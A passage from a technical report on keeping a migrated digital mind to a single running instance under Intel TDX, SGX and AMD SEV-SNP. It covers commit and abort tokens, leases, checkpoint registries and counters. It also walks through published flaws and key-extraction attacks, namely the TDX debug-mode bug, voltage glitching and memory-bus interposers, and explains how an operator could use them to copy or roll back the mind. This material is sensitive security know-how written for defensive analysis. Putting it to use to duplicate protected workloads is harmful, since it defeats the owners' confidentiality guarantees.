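The success message is an ordinary message between the hosts, and A's module does nothing with it. If the network loses it, A keeps an M that it can't run. A false or premature success message is more dangerous. Intel allows A's host to start dismantling M on A at any time, and says only that the host will typically wait for news that the import has succeeded. If the host starts too early and the import then fails, it has destroyed the only complete M.

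During post-copy, B has already committed and can't issue an abort token. M runs on B until it needs a page that hasn't arrived, and B's host must then get it from A. If A has failed, the page is lost unless a host had already exported it and kept the encrypted copy elsewhere. A failed import also ends the session, and B then accepts no more pages. Intel writes that the TD can then continue running normally, but this can hardly be true of a digital mind with part of its memory missing.

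The operator can avoid this by sending all of M's memory before the commit. The blackout may be longer, but M no longer needs A once it runs on B. Intel already requires all memory to be sent before the commit for any TD set up for TDX Connect, its feature for attaching devices directly to a TD.

### Could anyone rescue M from A after B is gone?

The hardest case in the table is the fire that destroys B between the start token and the commit. A still has M intact, but its module won't run M without an abort token, which B can no longer issue.

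The proof above applies to machines that can only exchange messages, but people can also inspect the hardware. If an inspector finds that B's processor has melted, the enforcer can safely let A resume, even though A could never have confirmed over the network that B was destroyed.

Intel's draft has no function that accepts an inspector's report, but an enforcer might be able to build one into the MigTD. A's module accepts an abort token if it verifies under the backward key, which the MigTD on A handled at the start of the migration. A MigTD that kept the key could apparently produce a valid abort token itself. The enforcer could approve a MigTD designed to produce the token only after it receives the enforcer's signed statement that B is gone.

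This MigTD would have to keep running after the key exchange, which Intel doesn't otherwise require. It would also create a new way to fork M, because an operator who showed the inspector the wrong burnt-out server could keep M running on B and also get it back on A. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how valuable M is and how reliably the enforcer can identify a damaged processor.

### What if the network loses the migration key in SGX?

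In the SGX design by Gu and colleagues, the source machine permanently gives up the enclave state when it sends the migration key. If the key doesn't arrive, the destination machine has an encrypted checkpoint it can't open.

Resending the same encrypted message would be safe, because only the enclave at the other end of the secure channel can read it. If that enclave still exists, resending could save M. But if B has crashed, a new enclave there can't read the message without the channel's secret, and A's control thread allows only one channel.

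TDX handles a failed import better because B can still return an abort token after receiving the start token. Gu and colleagues don't describe any message that would let A resume after it has sent the key.

Both designs lose M if B is destroyed during a certain period of the move, and that period could be longer in TDX. In TDX, it begins when A issues the start token and ends when B's host commits, and Intel's draft doesn't require the host to commit promptly.

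### When the host withholds a token

A hostile host can stop M deliberately by letting A issue the start token and then keeping the token from B. A's module can't resume M, but the host can later deliver the token and let M continue normally, or demand money for doing so. To an outsider, this looks the same as a broken network.

Gu and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model because migration doesn't introduce it. Accordingly, they require only that a secure migration not lead to a running state that couldn't otherwise exist, so a migration can meet their definition even if M never runs again.

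Migration can make it harder for others to undo the damage when a host stops M, though it gives the host no new power to stop it. If a host refuses to schedule M on A, a court or a new owner can take over the machine and start M again, as long as the power stays on. If the host has obtained the start token and then destroyed B, even a cooperative new owner can't use the M on A. The operator can also blame the network, and the enforcer will struggle to prove otherwise.

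A licensor who cares only about the cap can ignore this, but it matters to someone appointed to look after M's interests. Hardware won't help that person much, so they would need a contract with penalties for long blackouts, or machines run by two operators who don't trust each other. The second operator could at least testify that it never received a token. It could also abort the import on B and send the abort token to A, but A's host would still have to deliver it to the module.

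### How a lease would let A start again

A lease is a permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it. Intel's draft of TDX migration has no leases, but a future version could add them. B's module would stop M if 60 seconds passed without a renewal from A. A could wait until the lease had certainly expired and then resume its own copy of M.

The earlier argument doesn't apply here because the lease relies on time as well as messages. Once the lease expires, M can't be running on B, so A no longer needs to find out whether B ever started it.

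A's waiting time has to allow for inaccurate clocks. Suppose each clock runs within 1% of the true rate. If B's clock is 1% slow, 60 seconds on it take 60/0.99, or about 60.6, true seconds. If A's clock is 1% fast, it shows about 61.2 seconds for the same interval. For a lease of length *L* and a maximum clock error *ε*, the waiting time *W* on A's clock must satisfy

$$W \ge L \cdot \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} = 60 \times \frac{1.01}{0.99} \approx 61.2 \text{ seconds}$$

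B should count its lease from when it requests the renewal, and A should count from when it grants the request. The two clocks don't need to agree on the time of day. A's count always starts later, so network delays can only shorten B's lease. If B counted from the arrival of A's reply, a host could hold the reply for an hour and start M on B after A had already resumed it. B's request should also contain a fresh random number that A repeats in its reply, so that the host can't use an old reply for a new request.

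Avoiding a duplicate depends on clocks that the host can't alter. If the host could make B's clock run at half speed, M would stay on B for two minutes while A resumed after one. A remote time server wouldn't solve the problem, because the host could delay its replies and leave B's time behind the actual time.

The module, not M's own code, would also have to enforce the lease. If M checked the clock itself, a host could interrupt it just after the check, wait an hour, and let it continue. M would then carry out at least a few more instructions while another copy of M was running on A.

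### Why a lease turns a loss into a rollback

A's copy of M dates from the moment A paused it. If M runs on B for three weeks, with the lease renewed every minute, and B then fails, A will resume a copy that is three weeks out of date. Other people may remember promises M made in those weeks, but the resumed copy will have no record of them. The lease keeps M from being lost, but only by rolling it back to an earlier version.

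The operator also can't switch off A, although the move was probably meant to get M off A. If A fails, the renewals stop, and M then stops on B.

A shorter trial period would reduce both problems. A could renew the lease for the first minute, then give up M for good and send B permanent permission to run it. M could then lose only about a minute of activity. But the Two Generals problem would still apply to that final message. If it got lost, B's lease would run out and A could no longer resume M. M would be stuck until the message got through, and would be lost if B failed first.

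The enforcer, rather than A, could grant the leases. The operator could then remove A, but any outage of the enforcer's server longer than the lease would stop M.

A dishonest operator could also use the lease to cause rollbacks deliberately. The operator could move M to B, ask M a question, cut the network, and let A resume M from its state before the question. About a minute later, the operator could try again with different wording. This is the password attack from the beginning of the report, but it doesn't require running two instances at once. TDX's abort token prevents this attack, because B can issue one only if M has never run there. An enforcer who worries about rollback as well as duplicates may therefore prefer to risk losing M.

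### How an electronic purse handled lost transfers

Designers of electronic money had to solve a similar problem, because a payment must not leave the same money on two cards. *An Electronic Purse* (Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock, 2000) presents a simplified version of Mondex, a real smartcard system. Each card is a purse that holds money and must protect its own transactions without a central controller. Someone may pull a card out of the reader at any moment, the connection may lose messages, and an eavesdropper may record messages and replay them.

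Suppose the payer has £100, the payee has £20, and they agree on a payment of £30. After both cards have exchanged details, the payment takes three messages:

1. The payee's card requests the £30.
2. The payer's card reduces its balance to £70 and then sends the value.
3. The payee's card increases its balance to £50 and sends an acknowledgement.

The payer's card debits first, just as machine A stops M before machine B may start it. If the network loses the message carrying the value, the cards hold £70 and £20, and £30 is lost, but it can't appear on both cards.

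Stepney and colleagues state two rules about the totals. If *b* is a purse's balance and *l* is the amount it has lost in failed transfers, with primes for the values after an operation, then

$$\sum b' \le \sum b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum (b' + l') = \sum (b + l)$$

The inequality means that no operation creates money, which corresponds to "at most one" for M. The equation means that all money is accounted for. This doesn't correspond to "at least one", because money can still be lost as long as the system can trace the loss.

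To make losses traceable, a card records the details if it abandons a transfer when money might be missing. The payee's card does this if it has requested the money but not yet received it, and the payer's card does it if it has sent the money but not yet received the acknowledgement.

If both cards have a record of the same transfer, the £30 is definitely gone and the bank can safely replace it. The money can't turn up later, because every transfer has its own sequence numbers and the payee's card rejects messages from a transfer it has abandoned. If only the payer's card has a record, the money arrived but the acknowledgement got lost. If only the payee's card has one, the payer never sent the money.

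The payee's record therefore has the same effect and the same limitation as an abort token. If someone destroys the payee's card before anyone reads it, the bank can't tell from the payer's record alone whether the money arrived.

### What the Mondex proof covers

Stepney and colleagues proved by hand that the message protocol behaves like a simple model in which a payment happens in one step, is recorded as lost, or doesn't happen. External evaluators checked the proofs. In *Verification of Mondex electronic purses with KIV*, Haneberg, Schellhorn and colleagues later repeated the proofs with a theorem prover and confirmed the result, but still found small errors in the handwritten proofs and the theory behind them. Schellhorn reports in *ASM Refinement Preserving Invariants* that several other groups have verified Mondex by machine.

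So researchers can prove a "no duplicates" rule for a protocol that has to survive lost messages and power cuts. An enforcer could reasonably ask for a similar proof for M's migration, since the formal analysis of SEV-SNP by Paradžik and colleagues didn't include a one-instance property. The original Mondex proof assumes that nobody can forge the important messages, but Haneberg and colleagues extended it to cover a protocol that protects those messages from forgery.

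### Why a log can't replace a mind

The Mondex log works because any £30 can replace any other. The record contains the amount, which is all the bank needs to reimburse the customer. When the bank pays, the total returns to what it was before.

A similar record for M might contain its name, the two machines and the time of the transfer. If B stays up long enough to record that it abandoned the import, M may not need replacing, because A can resume it. But if M's state is gone, this record isn't enough to rebuild it. An insurer could pay the licensor for the lost income, which might satisfy the licensor but wouldn't bring M back. A record that could be used to rebuild M would have to include its entire state, which would make it a stored image of M.

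The record would still help the enforcer, because before anyone restarts M from a stored image, the enforcer needs evidence that no copy of M is still running on A or B.

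## How have flaws turned a protected move into a possible copy?

As long as the TDX modules, the MigTDs and the processors work as Intel designed them, a crash or network split during a migration can suspend or destroy M but can't leave both machines running it. Since 2019, researchers have published flaws in the TDX migration code and ways to steal the keys that AMD and Intel processors use for attestation. Several of these would have let an operator read M's state during a move, and anyone who can read all of it can run a copy.

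### A debug setting that changed during the import

In mid-2025, Google and Intel examined version 1.5 of the TDX module, which introduced live migration. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The new features added 34,862 lines of code. The reviewers read the module's interface functions, searched the code with two analysis tools (which found little) and with Google's Gemini, and tested their ideas on a machine with TDX.

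The reviewers left out the MigTD because it "wasn't considered ready". Their report therefore gives an enforcer no evidence about whether the MigTD performs its most important function, sending each session key to only one destination.

The review found five vulnerabilities. Google also flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's own account of the project (Valamehr, 2026). The most serious of the five vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-30513, concerns debug mode.

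A host can create a TD in debug mode, which lets the host read and change the TD's memory so that developers can find errors. The attestation report shows the setting, so an enforcer would never give secrets to an M in debug mode. A migratable TD isn't allowed to be in debug mode, and the module on machine B checks this when M's settings arrive.

However, the module made this check during the import and didn't repeat it at the end. It also kept no general record that an import had begun. A hostile host on B could interrupt the import and start the ordinary procedure for creating a TD. That procedure failed, but only after it had switched on debug mode. The module didn't detect the change when the import resumed.

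The host could then read the key that protected the migration data and decrypt everything A sent. The attack also damaged the TD on B, which could no longer receive M's virtual processors. Swidowski and colleagues write that an attacker could get around this by building another TD from the decrypted data and destroying the damaged one.

The attack needs only one machine. A host can act as both source and destination, begin a migration and never finish it. M keeps running, and the host can read its memory at any time.

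Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a single machine, up to obtaining the key. They didn't report building and running the second TD, but that step requires no further flaw in TDX.

### Why the commit protocol didn't prevent a duplicate

Suppose the operator pauses M on A, sends its complete state to B, and cancels the migration before A issues a start token. Both modules follow the commit protocol, so M resumes on A and the damaged TD on B never runs.

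But the operator now has M's decrypted memory and register contents, and can load them into a new TD or an ordinary virtual machine. The module doesn't require a start token for either, because neither is part of a migration. The tokens control only which of two particular TDs may run, so they don't restrict what happens to M's data once someone can read it.

Attestation wouldn't stop the copy either. The enforcer would refuse to send M's secrets to the new TD, but M's memory already contains them.

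The commit protocol therefore works only while M's state stays confidential. A duplicate in an ordinary virtual machine would also be worse off than the original, because the operator could read its thoughts, edit them, and restart it from any earlier point.

### How Intel fixed the flaw

Intel added a new operation state that marks an import as started. In this state, the module refuses to begin the ordinary creation procedure.

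Intel (2026) rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 on the current severity scale and 7.9 on the previous one. It affected module versions up to 1.5.20 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, and up to 2.0.12 on other Xeon 6 models. Intel sent corrected versions to its customers between September and December 2025, and the two companies published the flaw on 10 February 2026.

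Google found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its confidential computing customers. This is reassuring for those customers, but the enforcer can infer little from it about an operator who controls both the host and its logs.

The other four vulnerabilities let an attacker read parts of the module's own memory. They scored between 4.1 and 4.4 for severity on the older scale. One let a host with its own malicious MigTD read up to 8 KB. Swidowski and colleagues don't describe a way to copy a TD with any of these four alone, but the leaked data could help an attacker get past the module's other defences.

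### When the operator supplies the MigTD

Microsoft had reviewed the same version with Intel two years earlier. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel on Intel® TDX1.5*, report that they examined 29 possible lines of attack over four months and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Four of these were in live migration:

| Flaw | What a hostile host could do | Intel's fix |
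|---|---|---|
| The import accepted altered identity data | Make its own program look like M in an attestation report | Version 1.5.05 |
| A MigTD could reconnect to a TD under a forged identifier | Take control of the migration of an M that was already running | Version 1.5.05 |
| The attestation report kept the old MigTD's hash after a reconnection | Hide a change in the MigTD | Version 1.5.05 |
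| The import didn't check some values | Corrupt the module's memory | Version 1.5.01.02 |

The first flaw came from a circular dependency. The enforcer uses M's attestation report to decide whether M's MigTD is trustworthy. But during a migration, the safety of the data behind that report depended on the MigTD. An operator could start its own program, migrate it with a malicious MigTD, and change its recorded identity to M's during the migration.

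This could have let the operator start a copy of M, though it didn't copy a running M. If M's mental state is on an encrypted disk and the enforcer releases the disk key after attestation, the false M would receive that key. The operator could then decrypt the disk and start as many copies as it wanted.

The host could also make the false report show the migratable attribute as off. On the affected versions, an enforcer who refused to send secrets to any migratable M could therefore still have sent them to an impostor.

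The second flaw led more directly to a duplicate. An Intel feature let a MigTD reconnect to a TD it had served before. The module identified the MigTD by an ID, which the host could forge using the first flaw. A malicious MigTD could thus replace the approved one after M had passed attestation, then give M's session keys to the host.

Intel fixed the first flaw by keeping the hash of the destination's MigTD in the report, so that migration data can't overwrite it. It fixed the second and third by removing the reconnection feature. Hania and Netzer, in *Compromising confidential compute and then fixing it*, appear to date the two corrected releases to December 2023 and May 2024.

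Another of Microsoft's six findings was unrelated to migration but could have defeated the one-instance rule. A processor feature that records a program's execution could write its log over the TDX module's memory, which allowed a host to take over the module. The host could then presumably mark M as runnable on A after B had started it. Intel has fixed this too.

Hania and Netzer write that bugs were hard to find and that the review significantly raised their confidence in confidential computing. They attribute most of the vulnerabilities to differences in what the two companies assumed about possible attackers. But one of Intel's fixes was to check that an imported TD is migratable, and the flaw Google found in 2025 let a host change the same group of settings after the module had checked them. Two careful reviews make the code safer, but the second review's results suggest that an enforcer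 shouldn't assume all the flaws have been found.

### Sending M to a machine that isn't what it claims to be

All of these flaws were in Intel's module. An operator can also leave the software on A untouched and deceive it about the destination. Trusted code on A checks an attestation signature from B before A sends M. An operator who has stolen a signing key from a genuine processor can produce that signature on an ordinary computer.

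In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert found a flaw in how the AMD Secure Processor checked its firmware on first-generation Epyc server processors, which used the original SEV. They exploited it to load their own firmware and extract the private endorsement keys of three chips.

With one such key, an attacker can pose as a valid destination. A's firmware accepts the signature, encrypts M's memory under fresh transport keys, and sends those keys to the attacker in a form the attacker can decrypt. This works even if A's firmware has no flaw, and the stolen key can come from any chip. The attacker must also be able to start a migration, which an operator always can, and M's policy must allow migration, as it does for any M that its owner wants to be movable.

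AMD had already corrected the firmware, but the processors still accepted older signed versions, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed one. The endorsement key was also the same for every firmware version and remained valid for the life of the chip, so a key stolen before an update still worked afterwards.

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the key from the firmware version as well as from a secret in the chip. AMD adopted a similar scheme for SEV-SNP. For one firmware component, it works roughly as follows. The chip has a starting secret for the highest possible version, 255, and obtains the secret for version *v* by applying a hash function *H* repeatedly:

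$$s_v = H^{\,255-v}(s_{255})$$

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so version 10 firmware can calculate the secrets for versions 9 and below, but not for version 11. If someone steals the version 10 secret, updating to version 11 gives the chip a new key that the thief can't derive. An enforcer can then require version 11.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) broke this scheme with a physical attack. They briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage as it started up, which made it accept their own code as genuine firmware. They labelled this code as version 255, so the chip gave it the starting secret, from which they could derive the key for every version.

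The attack worked on the first three generations of Epyc, the only ones with SEV at the time. The controller and flash programmer cost about $42 together, and preparing one processor took less than four hours. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. Buhren and Krachenfels suggested using a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, so that an attacker's code would produce a different key that no enforcer would accept.

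Under SEV-SNP, a stolen key lets an attacker forge a migration agent's attestation report. The honest agent on A would accept the forged report and send M's context with the key to M's memory. The formal analysis of SEV-SNP leaves this weakness open by assuming a secure channel between the agents.

### Stealing keys from the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 extended the problem to Intel's server processors and newer AMD chips. They exploit the motherboard bus that carries protected data between the processor and the memory chips. The processor encrypts this data, but an attacker with access to the machine can record or alter the traffic using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the memory and the processor.

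Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and a team from KU Leuven and Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the two teams worked independently and published within days of each other. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys from the memory traffic of SGX machines. Both attacks targeted DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the interposers used in the attacks cost $50 to $1,000 and that neither attack relied on a software bug.

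The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended WireTap to DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. It exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values and use it to reconstruct a signing key while a program is using the key.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, the generations that support TDX, as affected. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they also extracted keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on an AMD machine, even with AMD's protection against this kind of observation switched on.

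The dictionary method works only for data with few possible values, so reading an entire mind from the bus would probably be impractical. A stolen attestation key is far more useful, because the operator could use it to present an ordinary computer as a TDX machine with an approved MigTD. The honest MigTD on A would then send that computer M's session key, and A's module would export M to it.

The false destination could also return M to A. It would choose the backward key itself, so it could apparently issue an abort token that A accepts. M would then resume on A while the operator kept a complete decrypted copy.

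### Do physical attacks matter if the vendors exclude them?

Neither vendor intends to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel says TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News reports no evidence of real attacks and says software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

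This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud provider has guards and cameras, and it would lose a lot of business if it attached interposers to its own servers. The customer mainly needs protection from hackers and individual dishonest employees, few of whom could open a server unnoticed.

For M's enforcer, the suspected attacker is the operator, who owns the servers and employs the guards. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access when they designed their SGX migration, but Intel and AMD do not promise that the processors M would run on can resist one.

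Guarding A and B wouldn't be enough, because the operator can take the key from any suitable processor, including one bought secondhand. The enforcer could keep a list of approved chips and accept only a MigTD or migration agent that checks it, which would make a key from an unlisted chip useless. But somebody other than the operator would have to guard every listed machine, both before and after it joined the list, so the one-instance rule would depend on people and physical security as well as on hardware.

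### A patch can't recall a copy

When Intel fixes a flaw in TDX, it can raise the module's security version number, which appears in attestation reports. After publishing the 2026 vulnerabilities, Intel planned to start TCB recovery, a process that lets customers check whether a machine has the latest updates. The enforcer can then refuse to approve an M on a machine with the old module.

The enforcer has to apply the same rule to every machine M might move to. CVE-2025-30513 was a flaw in the destination's module, so updating A doesn't protect M if the migration policy still allows an old version on B. Swidowski and colleagues warned about this and advised customers to keep migration switched off until the fix was fully deployed.

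The update does not affect a copy that already exists. If M was migratable and ran on an affected version in 2025, the operator could have copied it at any time before the update. The enforcer can find out that M was exposed, but the new attestation report doesn't show what the operator did earlier, and M would not have detected the copying.

A bank in this situation would replace its passwords and keys, making any stolen ones useless. The enforcer can likewise replace the credentials M uses for outside services, which would stop a duplicate from acting in M's name. But the duplicate could still think and work without them. An operator could keep it running on a private computer for years, and no update to TDX would reach it.

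### Migration data recorded today

Even after a flawless move, the operator may still have a recording of the encrypted transfer, which is harmless only while the key stays secret. Many secrets lose their value within twenty years, but if the transfer contained a mind, the recorded copy could still be run after that time.

The most discussed long-term threat is a large quantum computer, which would affect the two parts of the encryption very differently. TDX encrypts the migration data with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key. The best general quantum method for finding such a key, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps from about 2²⁵⁶ to

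$$\sqrt{2^{256}} = 2^{128}$$

This is still far beyond any foreseeable computer. The encrypted memory itself should therefore remain safe.

But the key has to get from A to B, and this step may be weaker. Older versions of SEV use a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the two machines' firmware, as Buhren and colleagues describe. Shor's algorithm, another quantum method, could break the usual forms of this exchange. An operator who had recorded both the exchange and M's memory could then calculate the transport keys and decrypt the memory.

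For TDX, the answer depends on how the MigTDs set up the secure channel that carries the session keys. If they use ordinary Diffie-Hellman, including its common elliptic-curve version, the same attack would work on a recording. AMD doesn't specify the channel between SEV-SNP migration agents, so the enforcer would have to examine each agent. In both cases, the enforcer should require a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024.

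The attestation signatures are less urgent than the key exchange. They have to be unforgeable only during the move, because forging one in 2046 wouldn't reveal a key that A sent in 2026. The key exchange has to keep that key secret for as long as anyone would object to a second M.

Under SEV-SNP, where M keeps the same offline encryption key, an operator with a stolen attestation key may be able to decrypt recorded moves without a quantum computer. Suppose the operator records three honest moves of M and a fourth that goes to a false agent. That agent receives the key to all four recordings, and the operator can start M from any of them.

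## Can a digital mind have checkpoints without gaining a duplicate?

An operator who has a recording of M's transfer and its key can start M at any time. A checkpoint is also an encrypted image and a key, but somebody makes it deliberately so that M can survive a crash. A suspended image that a host could wake counts as an M that can run, so an operator who can open a checkpoint of a running M already has two Ms, even if nobody ever loads the checkpoint.

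### Why restoring M looks like an attack

Suppose M's operator saves a checkpoint every night. On Tuesday afternoon A's power supply fails, and the operator restores M from Monday night's image. The following Tuesday afternoon, M refuses a request. The operator switches A off, restores M from the previous night's image and rephrases the request.

In both a rollback attack and a legal restoration, a machine loses power, a new enclave starts from the approved program, and the enclave loads a genuine but outdated image. Gu and colleagues write that there is technically no difference between the two. The operator's motive differs, but the processor can't detect it.

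The new enclave can't find out by itself what happened, because the old one's memory is gone in both cases. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about any restart after a crash. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) adds that the hardware protects a program only while it runs, so stored state is open to rollback once the power is off.

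The operator could also create a fork by restoring M on B while A is still running. The enclave on B cannot check whether A is running, so this looks like an honest recovery too. Safe restoration therefore requires information from a trustworthy source outside the processor.

### Intel leaves snapshots out of TDX migration

Intel's April 2026 draft lists "Image Snapshot and Jumpstart" as a use that TDX migration does not support. With a snapshot, unlike a migration, the destination need not be running when the host prepares the image, the source need not be running when a host loads it, and the image may stay in storage indefinitely.

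Intel's stated reason is that snapshots have additional security requirements, which the draft doesn't cover or list. The migration protocol suggests that one would be preventing a snapshot from running on more than one machine. During migration, TDX keeps M in one place because A gives up M to a single destination, which can then either commit or return an abort token. A snapshot has no destination when A makes it, so no machine could commit or return a token, and any number of machines might load the image later.

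Intel mentions that a TD could instead "un-hibernate the image itself". M's own operating system would write M's memory to disk, as a hibernating laptop does, and read it back after a restart. The TDX module would treat the restarted M as an ordinary new TD, so the start and abort tokens would not be used. Whoever supplied the disk key would decide how many copies of M could start.

Under SEV-SNP, a migration agent could apparently checkpoint M by exporting it, keeping a copy of its context, and importing M back onto A, while the host kept the encrypted pages. The agent would then have to ensure that nobody used the stored context while M was running.

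### What M risks without checkpoints

The migration protocols take elaborate steps to handle the short window in which losing B destroys M. A rough calculation shows that this risk is small compared with the risk from ordinary crashes.

Suppose there are a million minds, and each moves once a month. In each move, the loss of B is fatal for half a second. Suppose also that 5% of machines fail each year, at random times, and that a failure destroys any mind on the machine. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the expected number of minds lost in the window each year is

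$$10^6 \times 12 \times \frac{0.5}{31.6 \times 10^6} \times 0.05 \approx 0.01$$

This is about one mind per century. Ordinary crashes would destroy

$$10^6 \times 0.05 = 50{,}000$$

minds every year. The gap is so large because each mind spends only six seconds a year in the window but is exposed to ordinary crashes all year.

The half-second and the 5% are assumptions. Intel says only that the blackout in a live migration is typically shorter than the timeout after which network connections break. But the comparison holds for much longer blackouts. If each one lasted an hour, about 68 minds a year would be lost during moves. The failure rate affects both results equally, so it doesn't change the ratio. The calculation leaves out hosts that deliberately withhold a token.

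Correlated failures would raise the estimate more. On average, about 0.2 of the million minds would be in the window at any given moment, so a power cut at a random time would rarely catch one. But an operator who empties a building ahead of a flood might move thousands of minds within minutes, perhaps to another building on the same power grid. The migration itself could also cause the crash. If a software bug destroyed B during the window in one move out of a million, 12 minds a year would die, over a thousand times the original estimate.

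Ordinary crashes can be correlated too. If a fire destroys a data centre running 100,000 minds, they all die on the same day. The long-run average could still be 50,000 deaths a year, but a checkpoint in the same building would burn too.

With hourly checkpoints stored elsewhere, each mind affected by the same 50,000 crashes would lose half an hour on average. The total loss would be less than three years of mental life. Checkpoints therefore matter far more than a shorter window to someone who looks after M's interests.

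### Four designs compared

An enforcer could forbid checkpoints or allow them under one of three kinds of control. All four options also depend on the processor and on the approved code that runs M.

| Design | What prevents two instances? | What does M lose in a crash? | Who else must be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | Nobody has an image to restore | Everything | Nobody |
| A registry holds the key | The registry releases the key only if the old M has stopped | Everything since the last checkpoint | The registry, and whoever confirms that M has stopped |
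| Several machines hold a counter | Only one restart can claim the latest checkpoint, but the old M must also stop | Everything since the last checkpoint | Enough of the machines that hold the counter |
| A standby waits for a lease | The standby can't run until the old M's lease has expired | Usually a second or so | Whoever grants the lease, and the clocks |

### A registry that holds the key

Gu and colleagues note that some earlier work disabled checkpoints for security. They wanted to keep checkpoints because cloud customers use them routinely. In their design, the control thread asks the enclave's owner for an encryption key before making a checkpoint. To restore the checkpoint, a new enclave has to attest itself to the owner and request the key.

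The owner thus has a log of every checkpoint and restoration. If the owner finds suspicious rollbacks in the log, they can restrict further rollbacks or ask the cloud operator to prove the suspicious ones were necessary.

Gu and colleagues considered an owner who rents machines from a cloud company and has a strong incentive to catch it cheating. But M's owner might also be its operator, and would then be approving its own rollbacks. An independent registry should therefore hold M's key. The enforcer could run the registry, or the licensor and M's representative could agree on an organization to run it.

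The log records that somebody restored M, but not whether the old M had stopped. If A stops responding, the registry could send an inspector to switch A off and on again. Under TDX, this would certainly destroy the instance of M on A, provided the inspector had the right machine.

The registry should also use a new key for each checkpoint and destroy the old key once the new checkpoint is safe. Otherwise, the operator could collect an image every night and ask on Friday to restore Monday's. Destroying the key makes every copy of an old image useless, including copies the registry has no record of. This fails if the key has leaked, which could happen through a restored M, since it has had the key in its memory. Gu and colleagues don't describe replacing keys this way.

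The registry might also lose a key by mistake, which would make M's checkpoint unusable. The registry could reduce this risk by splitting each key among five organizations so that any three could reconstruct it, but three dishonest organizations could then restore M without permission.

### Counters kept on several machines

A counter can replace some of the registry's judgement if M numbers its checkpoints the way it numbers its sealed files. Servers no longer have the SGX hardware counters, and a counter on A would be lost anyway if A burned down. In ROTE, a research system for SGX, enclaves on several machines therefore store counters for one another.

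Suppose *n* machines act as recorders of M's version number. Up to *u* of them may be unreachable, and an attacker may have rolled back up to *f* others to an earlier state. M stores each new number on at least *n* − *u* recorders, and after a crash it asks *n* − *u* recorders for the number. These two groups share at least *n* − 2*u* members. At least one shared member must still have the latest number, so

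$$n - 2u \ge f + 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge 2u + f + 1$$

A set of five recorders therefore still works when one is unreachable and two have been rolled back. M accepts the highest number it receives, because a rolled-back recorder can report an old number but not a future one.

An unlucky crash can make a counter dangerous to M. If M raises the counter from 40 to 41 and A fails before saving checkpoint 41, the only complete checkpoint is number 40, which M rejects as outdated. Brandenburger and colleagues describe this problem, in which an enclave wrongly reports a rollback by an honest server.

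If M saved checkpoint 41 before raising the counter, the operator could stop M between the two steps, restart it from checkpoint 40, and let it produce a different checkpoint 41. Both versions would match the counter, so the operator could choose between them. To prevent this, the recorders would have to store a hash of the checkpoint with its number.

Speed matters less for M than for a busy server. Brandenburger and colleagues object that hardware counters take several milliseconds per increment, which is slow for a program that handles many requests a second. That delay would be negligible for a mind that saves its state once an hour.

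Even a perfect counter leaves two gaps. First, the latest checkpoint may be nearly an hour old, so an operator could ask M a question, cut the power, restart M from that checkpoint and ask again. Second, the operator could start the latest checkpoint on B while M was still running on A. The recorders can ensure that only one restart claims a given checkpoint, but they can't stop a program that is already running, so the M on A would discover the problem only when it next tried to save. To prevent this, approved code on A would have to enforce a form of lease, stopping M whenever the code failed to reach the recorders in time.

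### Letting M's contacts remember

Brandenburger and colleagues built Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a system in which clients, the people and programs that use a service, keep a small record in place of a protected counter.

The enclave numbers each request and extends a hash that summarizes everything it has done. If *h* is the old hash, *o* the request, *t* its number and *i* the client, the new hash is

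$$h' = H(h \,\|\, o \,\|\, t \,\|\, i)$$

The client stores *t* and *h′* and sends them back with its next request. Suppose Ana has received the answer to request 120, and the operator then restores the service to its state at request 100. When Ana sends her next request, the enclave finds no record of request 120 and stops.

LCM detects a fork only under certain conditions. The operator could run one instance for Ana and another for Ben. If either client is later connected to the other's instance, the records conflict and reveal the attack. LCM also reports to clients which of their requests a majority of clients have seen. If Ana has been separated from most of the others, her new requests are never reported as seen by a majority, which should make her suspicious.

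LCM can help M's enforcer detect a duplicate but can't prevent one. An operator could run a second M on a private task where it met none of M's contacts, and nobody would have a record that conflicted with it. LCM also assumes that the clients are honest and trust each other.

Hourly checkpoints would also cause false alarms, because after an accidental crash, everyone who had talked to M since the last checkpoint would have a newer record than M. LCM avoids this by saving the state before it sends each answer. In tests, a small database running in SGX with LCM reached between 72% and 98% of its speed without LCM. Saving a mind before each sentence would be much slower, unless M saved only what had changed.

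### A standby that waits for a lease

The operator could also keep a suspended copy of M on B and update it every second. M would run on A under a lease, and if A failed, B could start M once the lease had certainly run out.

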